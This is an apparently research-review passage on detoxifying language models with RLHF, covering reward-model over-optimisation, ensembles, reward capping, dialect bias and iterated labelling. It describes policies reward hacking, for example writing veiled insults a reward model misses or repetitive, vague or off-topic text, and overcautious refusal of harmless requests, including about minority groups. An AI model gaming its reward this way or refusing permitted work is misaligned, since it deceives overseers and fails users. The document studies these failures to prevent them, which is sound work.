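A detoxified model can fail by writing more of the abuse that its reward model misses, or by writing text that is harmless but useless. The evidence for the second failure comes mainly from summarisation and helpful dialogue, but most of the mechanisms would carry over to detoxification.

A policy trained too hard against a reward model can start repeating itself. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) shows answers from a policy trained with PPO against a single reward model. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy named the right one and then repeated "It is a major hub for a variety of airlines", with small variations, until it ran out of space. The reward model seems to have learned to favour long answers regardless of content. A toxicity reward model could reward repetition for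 a different reason. Its toxic examples are unlikely to include one polite sentence written ten times, so they would not teach it to score such text low.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) collects examples of over-optimised replies and labels several of them "overly cautious". These replies open with an apology and a refusal to condone violence or self-harm. Such evasion is the closest parallel to detoxification, where a refusal is nearly always non-toxic. Mu and colleagues' first model was also evasive, refusing every harmless request.

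*Blandness.* Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained a model to write summaries without factual errors. The summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Toxicity training also rewards the absence of something, so a policy could learn to write short, vague text. When the reward concerns general quality, text can instead get longer. In the same study, training a model on human preferences between summaries doubled their length.

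A language model can earn a high reward by changing the subject. One of Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models gave a high score to a reply that had nothing to do with the question. A toxicity reward model is especially prone to this error because a pleasant remark about the weather is non-toxic after any prompt. If the labellers judged only whether text was toxic, the reward model has learned nothing about relevance.

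The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds exaggerated style to the list of symptoms, most of which are easy to monitor. Eisenstein and colleagues noticed that their dialogue model had started to answer in lists, and used a simple text pattern to measure how often it did so. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data, but about 50% of the model's answers after training. A detoxification project could track average length, the share of completions that contain an apology, and how often the same phrase recurs, and compare each with the original model's value. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to read some completions, even if toxicity scores are still improving.

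Correcting one symptom of over-optimisation, such as a reliance on length, may not prevent it. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version of DPO with a length correction, and it still over-optimised. They also found that smaller models relied on length much more than larger ones, which is a concern for projects that can't afford a large model.

### Stopping in time

The most direct remedy is to save the policy regularly during training, have people judge a random sample from each saved version, and keep the best one. This works for any reward model mistake that the labellers can recognise, but it can take many judgements. To have an 80% chance of telling a toxicity rate of 15% from one of 30%, labellers need to judge about 120 completions from each version. To tell 15% from 17.6%, the rates at β = 1.1 and β = 0.5 in the example, they need to judge more than 3,000. A small project can therefore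 catch a serious failure but can't identify the exact best version, so it makes sense to stop a little early when the results are unclear.

Cheaper substitutes for human judgement are less reliable. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between how accurately their models predicted held-out comparisons and the quality of the text they generated. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their policies with a large reward model, trained on the same human preferences as the smaller reward models, and with a general language model that had not used those preferences. The general model detected more over-optimisation.

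*EvalStop* (2026) automatically stops a run after several consecutive declines on an outside evaluation and keeps the best saved version. It requires several declines because a single one is often chance. If quality isn't changing and the measurements are independent, three checks will show two straight declines one time in six, and four checks will show three straight declines one time in 24. The method wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs, but the runs were simulations with curves modelled on Gao and colleagues' results, so the figure doesn't show how the method would perform with a few hundred human judgements per check.

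The team can use the labellers' judgements to retrain the reward model as well as to decide when to end the run. If labellers find veiled insults with high rewards, the team can add those examples to the training set.

### Using several reward models

An ensemble is a group of models that score the same text. Their errors should differ to some extent, so a policy will find it harder to exploit all of them at once. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores:

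- the mean;
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where the developer chooses λ.

Suppose four of five reward models score the veiled insult 2.2 and the fifth scores it −2. The mean is 1.36, the lowest score is −2, and the third rule with λ = 0.5 gives −0.05. If all five still score harmless text 2, every rule now ranks the insult below harmless text. Even with the mean, the share of veiled insults at β = 0.1 falls from 51% to about 0.02%. But if all five models score the insult 2.2, every rule also gives it 2.2, and the share stays at 51%.

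Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. They used a reward model with 7 billion weights, trained on human preferences, as the gold standard. In some runs, they also reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among labellers.

With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the mean of the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, but the other two rules did not. With PPO, those two rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent it, which noticeably limited the improvement.

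A reader comparing individual responses might find the benefit smaller than these percentages suggest. When the labels were noisy, responses produced with the variance rule beat those produced with single reward models 58% of the time with best-of-n and 63% with PPO. Four or five reward models were enough, and adding the fifth made little difference. Choosing the single best reward model may not prevent over-optimisation. In the study, training against the reward model with the worst loss on held-out comparisons did not lead to over-optimisation, while training against some with better losses did.

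Eisenstein and colleagues used labels from people and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five versions of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per task. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, they gave the top score to different responses more than half the time.

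On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling with a single reward model beat the original policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately raised it to 90%. Averaging the members' scores did about as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the lowest score was generally worse, except with small reward models. This partly contradicts Coste and colleagues, who found that taking the lowest score worked well, but their reward models were mostly very small.

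Even the ensemble with separate pretraining did not prevent the lists, the doubled length or the vague summaries, because all five reward models scored them highly. Ensembles hardly helped on the task of avoiding factual errors. The researchers suspect that every reward model led the policy to the same simple strategy of writing less. This is discouraging for detoxification, where an equally simple strategy is available.

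An ensemble can only reveal mistakes on which its members disagree. If a label set contains no veiled insults, or labellers marked them as harmless, five reward models trained on it may all make the same error. Starting from five unrelated open models would provide some of the variety of separate pretraining at little expense, though neither study tried it.

One advantage of yes/no labels is that an ensemble can use the resulting scores directly. Training on comparisons leaves each reward model's zero point arbitrary, so the lowest of five scores may just come from a model that scores everything low. Eisenstein and colleagues had to adjust their training to prevent this.

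Five reward models take five times as much computing to train and run as one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computing by using one shared network with three final layers, and reports gold scores similar to those of three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025), which merges several expert networks into a single reward model, cites evidence that separate low-rank adapters protect better against overoptimisation than separate final layers. This is plausible, since models that share nearly all their weights will share most of their mistakes.

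### Penalising uncertainty

The variance rule leaves open how large λ should be. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three ensemble rules from one formula:

cautious reward = −β · ln(average of e^(−r/β))

The average is over the scores that different reward models give the same text. The result approaches the mean score as β grows and the lowest score as β nears zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so λ should be 1/(2β).

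For the veiled insult, with four scores of 2.2 and one of −2, the full formula gives −1.2 at β = 0.5. The version that assumes a normal distribution gives −2.2, which is lower than any of the five scores, because four equal scores and one outlier are far from normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal version for small ensembles because the full formula is very sensitive to single low scores. But with only five models, the variance estimate it relies on is typically off by about 71%.

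Their work is purely theoretical, and the recommended λ is far from the values that have worked in practice. Coste and colleagues used a λ of 0.5 or less with a KL penalty of 0.01, for which the rule gives 50. Hahami and colleagues allow the level of caution to be set separately, and suggest that choosing λ freely may compensate for reward models whose uncertainty estimates are wrong. Training on the share of labellers who called a text toxic, instead of the majority label, might help correct those estimates.

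Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, need only one reward model. Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how easily an update could point the wrong way. The worst error is an advantage with the wrong sign, which would make a bad completion more likely. For each completion, the method calculates the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would flip the sign:

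Δ = |advantage| / distance of the hidden state from the group's average

It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution. For example, suppose two completions have hidden states that are both at a distance of 2. One is an insult with an advantage of −1.6, so Δ is 0.8. The other is a harmless remark with an advantage of −0.1, so Δ is 0.05. With ε at 0.04, the update for the insult keeps 95% of its strength, while the update for the remark keeps only 20%. This would reduce the training signal from tiny differences between harmless texts.

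The method beat ensembles and several other methods in most settings when tested on summaries and general instructions, with a gold reward model as judge. If the reward model gave a veiled insult a score of 2.2 and the harmless texts in its group a score of 2, the insult's advantage would be small, so the method would probably weaken the push towards it. If the insult scored 5, the method would do much less, because the advantage would look securely positive.

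### Capping the reward

Toxicity allows a simpler protection than most goals, because a text only has to be acceptable. If the developer caps the reward at 2 in the opening example, veiled insults score the same as harmless text, so the policy gains nothing by writing more of them, and the open toxicity still disappears. Veiled insults then make up 12.5% of completions at both β = 0.5 and β = 0.1, which is better than the uncapped reward's best result of 15.2%. The KL divergence also levels off at 0.22 nats, however small β becomes.

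The cap only prevents training from multiplying veiled insults and does not remove any. Their share still rises from 10% to 12.5% because they replace some of the openly toxic outputs. These figures come from arithmetic, not from an experiment.

A cap works best when nearly all harmless text reaches it. If the reward model scored many harmless remarks at only 0.9, as it did the one about late rent, a cap of 2 would still push the policy away from them and towards anything that reaches 2, including the insults. A lower cap avoids this but gives full reward to more doubtful text. A project that has collected only comparisons would also need some yes/no labels to set the cap.

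The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends limiting both the reward and how far the policy can drift, since neither limit is enough alone. In the example, once every completion scores 2, the reward no longer distinguishes between them, so only the KL penalty keeps the policy from drifting into repetitive or irrelevant text that also scores 2.

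## How classifier errors about groups and dialects reach the language model

Some of a reward model's errors fall mainly on text by or about particular groups of people. Training can pass these errors to the language model, which then avoids mentioning a group or writes badly when a user writes in that group's dialect. Most of the evidence comes from studies of older detoxification methods and from tests of reward models alone. Two of the studies below trained a language model against a reward model, but neither used a small set of toxicity labels.

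### From abusive comments to avoided subjects

People direct a lot of abuse at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are more common in abusive comments than in ordinary ones. A classifier trained on both kinds of comments can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, call this sampling bias. They distinguish it from annotation bias, which arises when labellers mistake an unfamiliar dialect for rudeness.

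Suppose a group's name appears in 5% of the toxic training texts and 1% of the acceptable ones. A simple classifier that weighs each word separately would subtract ln 5, or 1.6, from the logit of any text containing the name, so a harmless remark that would otherwise score 2.0 scores 0.4. Under the formula for the ideal policy, the remark becomes rarer relative to similar remarks without the name, by a factor of 5 at β = 1, 25 at β = 0.5, and nearly 10 million at β = 0.1. Modern networks read words in context and would usually subtract less, but even a small penalty matters when β is low.

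If the group's name is already in the prompt, this classifier lowers every completion's score by the same amount, so that penalty cancels out. Repeating the name in the completion lowers the score further, so the policy learns to change the subject.

A toxicity score from a similarly biased classifier won't reveal the problem. After Welbl and colleagues trained a model on heavily filtered text, the word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the completions that Perspective still scored above 0.5.

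### African American English in toxicity labels

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. Its speakers can say "I saw his ass yesterday" to mean simply "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

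For two widely used collections of labelled tweets, a dialect model estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the collection of about 25,000 tweets, and 0.35 with "abusive" in the collection of about 100,000.

Classifiers trained on these labels raised far more false alarms on tweets in the dialect. The one trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users. For the larger collection, the rates of false "abusive" labels were 26.0% and 4.5%. The real gap may be wider, because the test treated the original labels as correct. If labellers had wrongly called a harmless tweet offensive, the test counted a classifier's matching label as correct.

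Overall accuracy did not reveal the bias against African American English. The classifier trained on the smaller collection correctly labelled 94.3% of tweets in that dialect and 87.5% of the others, presumably because labellers had called most of the tweets in the dialect offensive. A project that checks its reward model by group should therefore compare how often it wrongly flags harmless text, as well as its accuracy.

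The problem extends beyond those two collections. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found racial bias in all of them.

Sap and colleagues also tested whether better instructions would help. They collected five new labels on each of 1,351 tweets, using different workers for each version of the task. With ordinary instructions, workers labeled tweets in African American English as potentially offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. The figure fell to 33.1% when the researchers told workers the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race.

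A project that writes its own instructions can easily make this change. But the new labels aren't necessarily more accurate, since three quarters of the workers were white and some may have answered leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

The same change may increase bias when a language model does the labelling. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models judged the traits of people who tweeted in each dialect, and stating the dialect increased their bias. The bias also grew when the models compared two tweets instead of judging each separately. A project that uses a model to produce comparison labels should check for both effects, although the study tested judgements of people, not of toxicity.

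### Detoxified models and minority dialects

Xu and colleagues applied four detoxification methods to a medium-sized GPT-2, then measured the resulting models' perplexity on existing harmless tweets. Higher perplexity means the model predicts the tweets less well. With PPLM, which steers the model with a small classifier, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on ordinary tweets and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities.

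Stronger detoxification widened the gap between the dialects. Without detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on versions of the same tweets in mainstream English. With GeDi, which uses a second language model to guide the first one's word choices, the ratio rose to almost 400 at the strongest setting tested.

Workers also noticed the difference when they compared completions from detoxified models with GPT-2's own, using 50 prompts in each dialect. The detoxified models did worse on topic, fluency and style when the prompt was in African American English, and were especially likely to change the subject. GeDi continued one such prompt with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

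Some of the damage could have occurred because the researchers detoxified the models with news-site comments but tested them on tweets. That difference alone wouldn't explain why the damage was greater for one dialect, though, because both versions of each tweet came from the same source.

Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern in their model trained on filtered web text. A model trained on unfiltered text predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, the unfiltered model predicted text about Hispanic Americans best, yet filtering worsened predictions of that text the most. Testing only the unfiltered model would therefore not have shown which group filtering would affect most.

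The researchers also gave the models tweets as prompts. Perspective detected at least one toxic completion in 25 for 72% of prompts in African American English and 59% of those in white-aligned English with the normal model, and for 22% and 14% with the filtered model. Human raters found no such gap, judging about 11% and 10% of the normal model's completions toxic and 2% and 4% of the filtered model's, with standard errors of 2 to 4 percentage points. With only 100 completions per group, a modest difference could have gone undetected, but much of the gap in Perspective's scores may reflect its own bias.

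Neither study trained a policy against a reward model. Xu and colleagues tested several methods to show that biased labels cause the problem, rather than any one technique. If they are right, reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because its reward model learns from the same kind of labels.

### Dialect bias in reward models

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models built to score general helpfulness and safety. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and used rules to translate the prompts and replies into African American English. All 17 models were less accurate at picking the better reply after translation, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but scored a reply that gave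 out the PIN higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

When the prompt was in African American English, all 17 reward models also scored a reply in mainstream English higher than the same reply in African American English. A language model trained on these rewards would learn to answer in mainstream English whatever dialect the user writes in.

However, the rules may have produced unnatural text, which a reward model could reasonably score lower. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models tended to score mainstream English higher, nine tended to score African American English higher, and two showed no clear difference. This test is also imperfect, because the texts had no prompts and text without a prompt is unusual input for a reward model.

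Newer models show no simple pattern either. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models, with 3 billion to 70 billion weights, the same reasoning problems in mainstream English and African American English, each with the same correct answer. Eight models scored the two versions differently, but the differences were small, and for every model, the dialect that scored higher depended on the type of problem. On average, mainstream English scored higher on problems about algorithms, and African American English scored higher on logic and planning.

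That test varied only the problem's dialect, so much of this bias would cancel out when training compares several answers to one prompt. Yang's results for individual words are harder to dismiss as an effect of the prompt, but they show the opposite pattern, with words found only in the dialect texts scoring higher than words found only in mainstream ones.

Even before detoxification, the language model also predicts African American English less well than mainstream English. In nine open base models, Yang found that the loss was about 0.56 nats per token higher on African American English than on the same problems in mainstream English. A biased reward model would add to this gap.

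### A reward model that also identifies groups

Faal and Schmitt designed their reward model to reduce this kind of bias. They trained it to identify whether a comment was toxic, the type of toxicity, and any gender, religion, race or sexual orientation mentioned. The six tasks shared one network, but each had its own small final layer. About 405,000 of the 1.8 million comments had labels for the groups they mentioned. Faal and Schmitt trained the network for two epochs on every task except toxicity detection, then for three more on all six. Only the toxicity output served as the reward.

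Training a network to recognise groups separately is meant to make it less likely to confuse a mention of a group with an insult. But the training doesn't prevent the toxicity layer from using the network's information about groups. If "Muslim" is more common in the toxic comments, the layer can still treat it as a sign of toxicity, and a clearer representation of religion in the network might make this easier.

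The trained policy was tested on BOLD, a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia about different groups. The table gives the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic completion in 20 tries, as scored by Perspective, and the perplexity of the completions. DAPT is further training on non-toxic text.

| Subject of the prompt | Toxic, GPT-2 | Toxic, DAPT | Toxic, Faal and Schmitt | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Perplexity, Faal and Schmitt |
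|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52.5% | 29.8% | 2.2% | 71.2 | 77.7 |
| Men | 43.4% | 24.4% | 2.0% | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| European Americans | 37.4% | 20.8% | 1.8% | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| African Americans | 44.7% | 24.8% | 1.8% | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| Asian Americans | 37.5% | 20.9% | 3.4% | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 43.0% | 28.0% | 2.0% | 81.1 | 74.2 |
| Religions | 45.3% | 30.4% | 2.0% | 71.2 | 95.1 |

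Measured toxicity fell by more than 90% for every group, and most of the gaps between groups nearly disappeared. However, the rate for Asian Americans, which had matched the rate for European Americans before training, was nearly twice as high afterwards.

These figures don't show that the policy still writes normally about each group. GPT-2's rates on these Wikipedia openings are about twice its 23% rate on harmless prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The gap may partly reflect Perspective's sensitivity to identity words. If so, the policy could have lowered its score by dropping those words. Counting how often completions stay on the subject would help settle this, and so would measuring how well the policy predicts existing text about each group.

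Perplexity on religion rose from 71 to 95, which suggests that something went wrong there. With DAPT it rose only to 77. The policy may have learned to avoid religious language and produced awkward sentences as a result, but perplexity can't show the cause. The figure also combines seven belief systems, so the change for one of them could be much larger. GPT-2's starting value for religion, 71.18, is identical to its value for women, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

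Faal and Schmitt's 2022 paper doesn't compare this reward model with one trained on toxicity alone. The other methods it tests use no reward model and differ in many other ways. The experiment therefore shows that PPO with this reward lowers Perspective scores across groups, but not that the extra tasks helped. A fair test would train two reward models on the same comments, one with the extra tasks and one without, and then train a policy against each to the same KL divergence.

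### What a small label set changes

A small set may contain no examples that mention some groups. If 1% of texts mention a particular group, a random sample of 80 will miss it 45% of the time. A sample of 500 will nearly always include that group, but if another group appears in only 0.2% of texts, the sample will miss it 37% of the time. For groups without examples, the reward model can only rely on what the underlying language model learned in pretraining.

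The information a reward model would need to learn a biased rule is readily available. Yang used a simple linear classifier to identify the dialect of a problem from the hidden states of nine open language models, and it was correct at least 99% of the time in each. A reward model's final layer is also linear, so if most of the toxic examples among 80 labels happened to be in one dialect, the layer could fit the labels largely by detecting the dialect.

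A small set also reflects the outlook of very few people. When Mozes and colleagues built their 150 examples of neutral and biased answers, one expert wrote every question and answer, then labelled them with two other people. Majority voting can correct a careless label, but it can't add topics or ways of speaking that the expert didn't think of.

On the other hand, one person can read the whole set. At 20 seconds per text, reading 500 takes under three hours, while reading the 1.8 million comments behind Faal and Schmitt's reward model would take about five years of full-time work. A reader can also correct imbalances. Suppose a group's name appears in 12 of 250 toxic texts and 2 of 250 acceptable ones. Adding 10 acceptable texts that mention the group makes the two rates almost equal. Mozes and colleagues similarly wrote answers to cover every consistent combination of their three labels,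 so that neutral answers, for example, didn't always have good explanations.

Balanced labels don't guarantee an unbiased reward model, because the underlying network may already contain biased associations. Developers can check for these by scoring sentences such as "My neighbour is Muslim and she loves gardening" with different groups filled in. The scores should barely change. To test for dialect bias, speakers can supply pairs of harmless sentences with the same meaning, one in the dialect and one in the standard form. These tests need few new labels, and any large difference in scores shows where to add examples.

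### Whose judgement the labels represent

Raters who follow their instructions can still produce different labels depending on the question they are asked. In a study by Sap and colleagues, workers given ordinary instructions said tweets in African American English were offensive to them in 26.9% of answers, but said the tweets could be offensive to anyone in 42.5%. Whoever trains the reward model has to choose which of these judgments it should learn.

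The project could write a single policy and have every labeller apply it. This makes the rules public, so users can read them and object. It also makes labels more consistent, which matters when there are only a few hundred. If labellers gave their personal reactions instead, the reward would depend on who happened to take the job.

The case for keeping raters' disagreements is that some raters know things others don't. Suppose one rater in five recognises a phrase as friendly within a community, and the others consider it an insult. A majority vote of five randomly chosen raters would call it toxic 94% of the time. A written policy doesn't fully solve this, because raters still have to recognise the friendly use before they can apply a rule about it.

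Zalouk and Chen's *Measuring and Reducing Bias in LLMs introduced by Reinforcement Learning* suggests how one community's preferences can affect a policy. Their reward model learned from votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users are mostly white men. After PPO training, the models' completions became less toxic following male pronouns and more toxic following female ones. But Zalouk and Chen didn't train a comparison model on votes from a different community, so the voters may not be the cause.

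Consulting members of a group won't always produce one answer. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model shouldn't use reclaimed slurs, even if people in the group can, because the model has no identity of its own, though they accept that some applications will need a different rule. A project that follows this view may still want its model to understand them in a prompt, so it can't simply reuse labels made for people's posts.

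A small project should probably use one written labeling policy but record each rater's vote separately. Members of the affected group should label text about the group or in its dialect, and the policy's author should read the cases where they disagree with other raters. Some of these cases will reveal a gap in the labeling policy. For the rest, training the reward model on the share of votes instead of the majority gives disputed text a score near zero, so the language model receives little reward or penalty for producing it.

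### Refusing harmless requests

A biased reward model can also make the language model refuse harmless questions about a group. Suppose a refusal scores 2.0, while a helpful answer scores 0.4 because it has to name the group. If the original model refused 2% of the time, the ideal policy at β = 0.5 would refuse about a third of the time.

Real systems have treated groups and dialects differently. Xu and colleagues mention Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam. In Mire and colleagues' tests, one reward model scored a sympathetic answer to a question about putting down a sick dog higher than a refusal, but scored the refusal higher when the replies were in African American English.

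Dialect doesn't always lead to more refusals. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, on 2,219 sentence openings from BOLD. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be a Black man. When the instruction was in African American English, refusals fell almost to zero, but the answers had a more negative tone, especially about politics and religion. The researchers used only one instruction for each dialect. The African American English one began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so the models may have been reacting to its casual style rather than to the dialect. The study also didn't isolate the effect of any reward model.

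For labellers to rate needless refusals low, developers need to ask them about usefulness as well as toxicity. After training, developers can ask the model the same harmless questions about different groups and in different dialects, then count the refusals. Detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 6% would take nearly 400 questions per group, but a simple search for apologies and stock phrases can find most refusals, so people need to check only the doubtful ones.

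## Collecting new labels and retraining in rounds

Training changes what a policy writes, so labels collected beforehand become less representative of its output. Suppose the original model writes a certain kind of insult once in 1,000 completions, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 0.55 points above harmless text. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy writes that insult about 20% of the time. A random sample of 1,000 completions from the original model would contain about one such insult on average, and would have a 37% chance of containing none. A sample of 200 from the trained policy would contain about 40. Labelling the trained policy's text therefore takes fewer labels to find the mistakes that matter most.

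*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 paper, corrects the reward model for this shift without new samples or labels. This saves money, but no correction can supply examples of the insult if the old labels include none.

### One round, step by step

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe repeated labelling as a loop:

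1. Sample completions from the current policy, which in the first round is the original model.
2. Have people label them.
3. Train a reward model on the labels.
4. Train a policy against that reward model, and use it as the current policy in the next round.

From the second round on, the developer has three decisions to make.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Which labels to train the reward model on | the newest; all of them; a fixed number drawn from every round |
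| Which reward model to use | the newest; the mean or lowest score of all so far; one model with their averaged weights |
| Where to restart the policy | the original model; the latest policy; a point between the two |

To find a point between the two, the developer applies this formula to every weight in the network:

new start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · previous result

If a weight was 0.2 at the start of the last round and 0.6 at the end, an η of 0.5 gives 0.4. With an η of 1, training continues from the latest policy.

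Restarting from the original model matters because the latest policy can carry old mistakes into the new round. In the earlier example, training at β = 0.1 produced a policy that wrote veiled insults 51% of the time. Suppose new labels teach the reward model to score those insults −2, and the next round uses a β of 1.1. If training restarts from the original model, the ideal policy is toxic 1.1% of the time. If training continues from the latest policy and measures the KL penalty against that policy, the ideal policy is toxic 2.7% of the time. Real training could do worse because it learns only from completions the policy samples, and an over-trained policy may have almost stopped writing some kinds of harmless text.

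### Four rounds with simulated labels

Wolf and colleagues tested these options on general instructions, using a gold reward model with 7 billion weights in place of human labellers. In each round, a policy with 410 million weights wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold reward model chose the better response in each pair. The proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million weights. They ran four rounds per method and used eight random seeds for all but one method, which had four because they lacked the computing power for more.

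Training the reward model on all the labels so far worked best, and its advantage was visible by the second round. Training on a fixed number of labels from every round came second, slightly ahead of training on only the newest labels. All three methods were much better than a single round. In the first round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once it had moved about 200 nats from the original model, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at that distance with all three methods. The responses had at most 256 tokens, so 200 nats is at least 0.8 nats per token, comparable to the 0.9 that Faal and Schmitt aimed for.

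The last reward model was trained on 4,000 pooled comparisons and the first on 1,000, so some of the improvement could come from the amount of data alone. But a reward model trained on only the newest 1,000 also prevented the collapse, which suggests that new labels help more than the same number of old ones. The experiment doesn't show that collecting labels in rounds works better than collecting them all at once, because the researchers never tested 4,000 labels collected at the start.

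Combining old and new reward models helped little at 70 million weights. At 160 million, using the mean or the lowest of their scores worked nearly as well by the fourth round as pooling the labels. Pooling is simpler because only one reward model has to run during policy training.

Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered; their average gold scores were no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a point between the original model and the previous round's policy gave steady improvement, especially with the larger reward model, but the worst runs still didn't recover. However, restarting from the original model repeats the policy training from the beginning in every round. Four rounds took about 35 hours on one graphics card, even with these small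 models.

Gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four, regardless of method. The average proxy and gold scores moved closer together with each round. But when the policy moved far from the original, the spreads of the two sets of scores still diverged, which a developer who checked only averages would miss.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also supports keeping old data. It updates the policy and the reward model over two rounds, using comparisons between the new policy's text and the old policy's. When the researchers trained the reward model on these comparisons alone, it became slightly worse. They suspect the earlier data keeps the reward model from forgetting what it had learned.

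### Labels gathered before or during training

In their 2019 work on GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues compared labels collected entirely before training with labels collected throughout. In the second case, they retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, each time from scratch on all the labels so far, while the policy continued without a restart. The number of labels they required at each point was

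labels = N₀ + (N − N₀) · [1 − (1 − t)²]

Here N₀ is the number of labels collected before training, N is the final total, and t is the share of policy training completed. Halfway through training, the labellers had supplied three quarters of the other N − N₀ labels. This schedule gives the reward model most of its data early, while leaving some labels for the policy's later output.

Collecting labels during training rather than beforehand made little difference for style. With 5,000 comparisons either way, labellers split 50–50 between the two policies on cheerful writing and 52–48 in favour of the one trained on labels collected during training on descriptive writing. For summaries, with 60,000 comparisons, they preferred the policy trained on labels collected during training 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news.

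The summary result is weaker than it looks, because each figure compares one training run with another. In the same tests, the Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. Doubling the labels is unlikely to have made the policy worse, so chance differences between runs can probably shift these figures by ten percentage points or more.

If reducing toxicity is more like changing style than like summarising, one batch of labels might be enough. But the style policies moved at most about half as far from the original model, per token, as the policies that collapsed in Wolf and colleagues' first round. A project's first labels should remain useful for longer if its policy changes less.

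Continuous labelling was also hard to run. OpenAI reports that labels typically had to come back within about 30 minutes, which left little time to check them. By the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. A bug in any part of the system stopped everything. The team concluded that it was better to alternate between collecting a large batch of labels and training on it, a loop that Wolf and colleagues later studied.

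### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Anthropic used such a loop on a much larger model, a chat assistant with 52 billion weights, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers talked to the assistant and chose between two replies at each turn. Roughly once a week for about five weeks, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and policies, and updated the assistant.

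The researchers also ran the best-controlled test available of fresh human labels. They trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. All the comparisons for the first policy came from the initial model. The second policy used about 15,000 from that model, 15,000 from best-of-n sampling, and 15,000 from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Since the totals were equal, the source of the comparisons must explain the difference, unless the two runs differed by chance or the crowdworkers had become better at the job. The researchers think the crowdworkers had likely improved.

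Later labels were also harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with people on 74% of held-out comparisons from the initial model, 70% from best-of-n sampling, and 67% from the weekly policies. As replies improve, the differences between them become subtler. Training makes a policy's text less varied, so the researchers collected labels on replies from several versions of the assistant at once.

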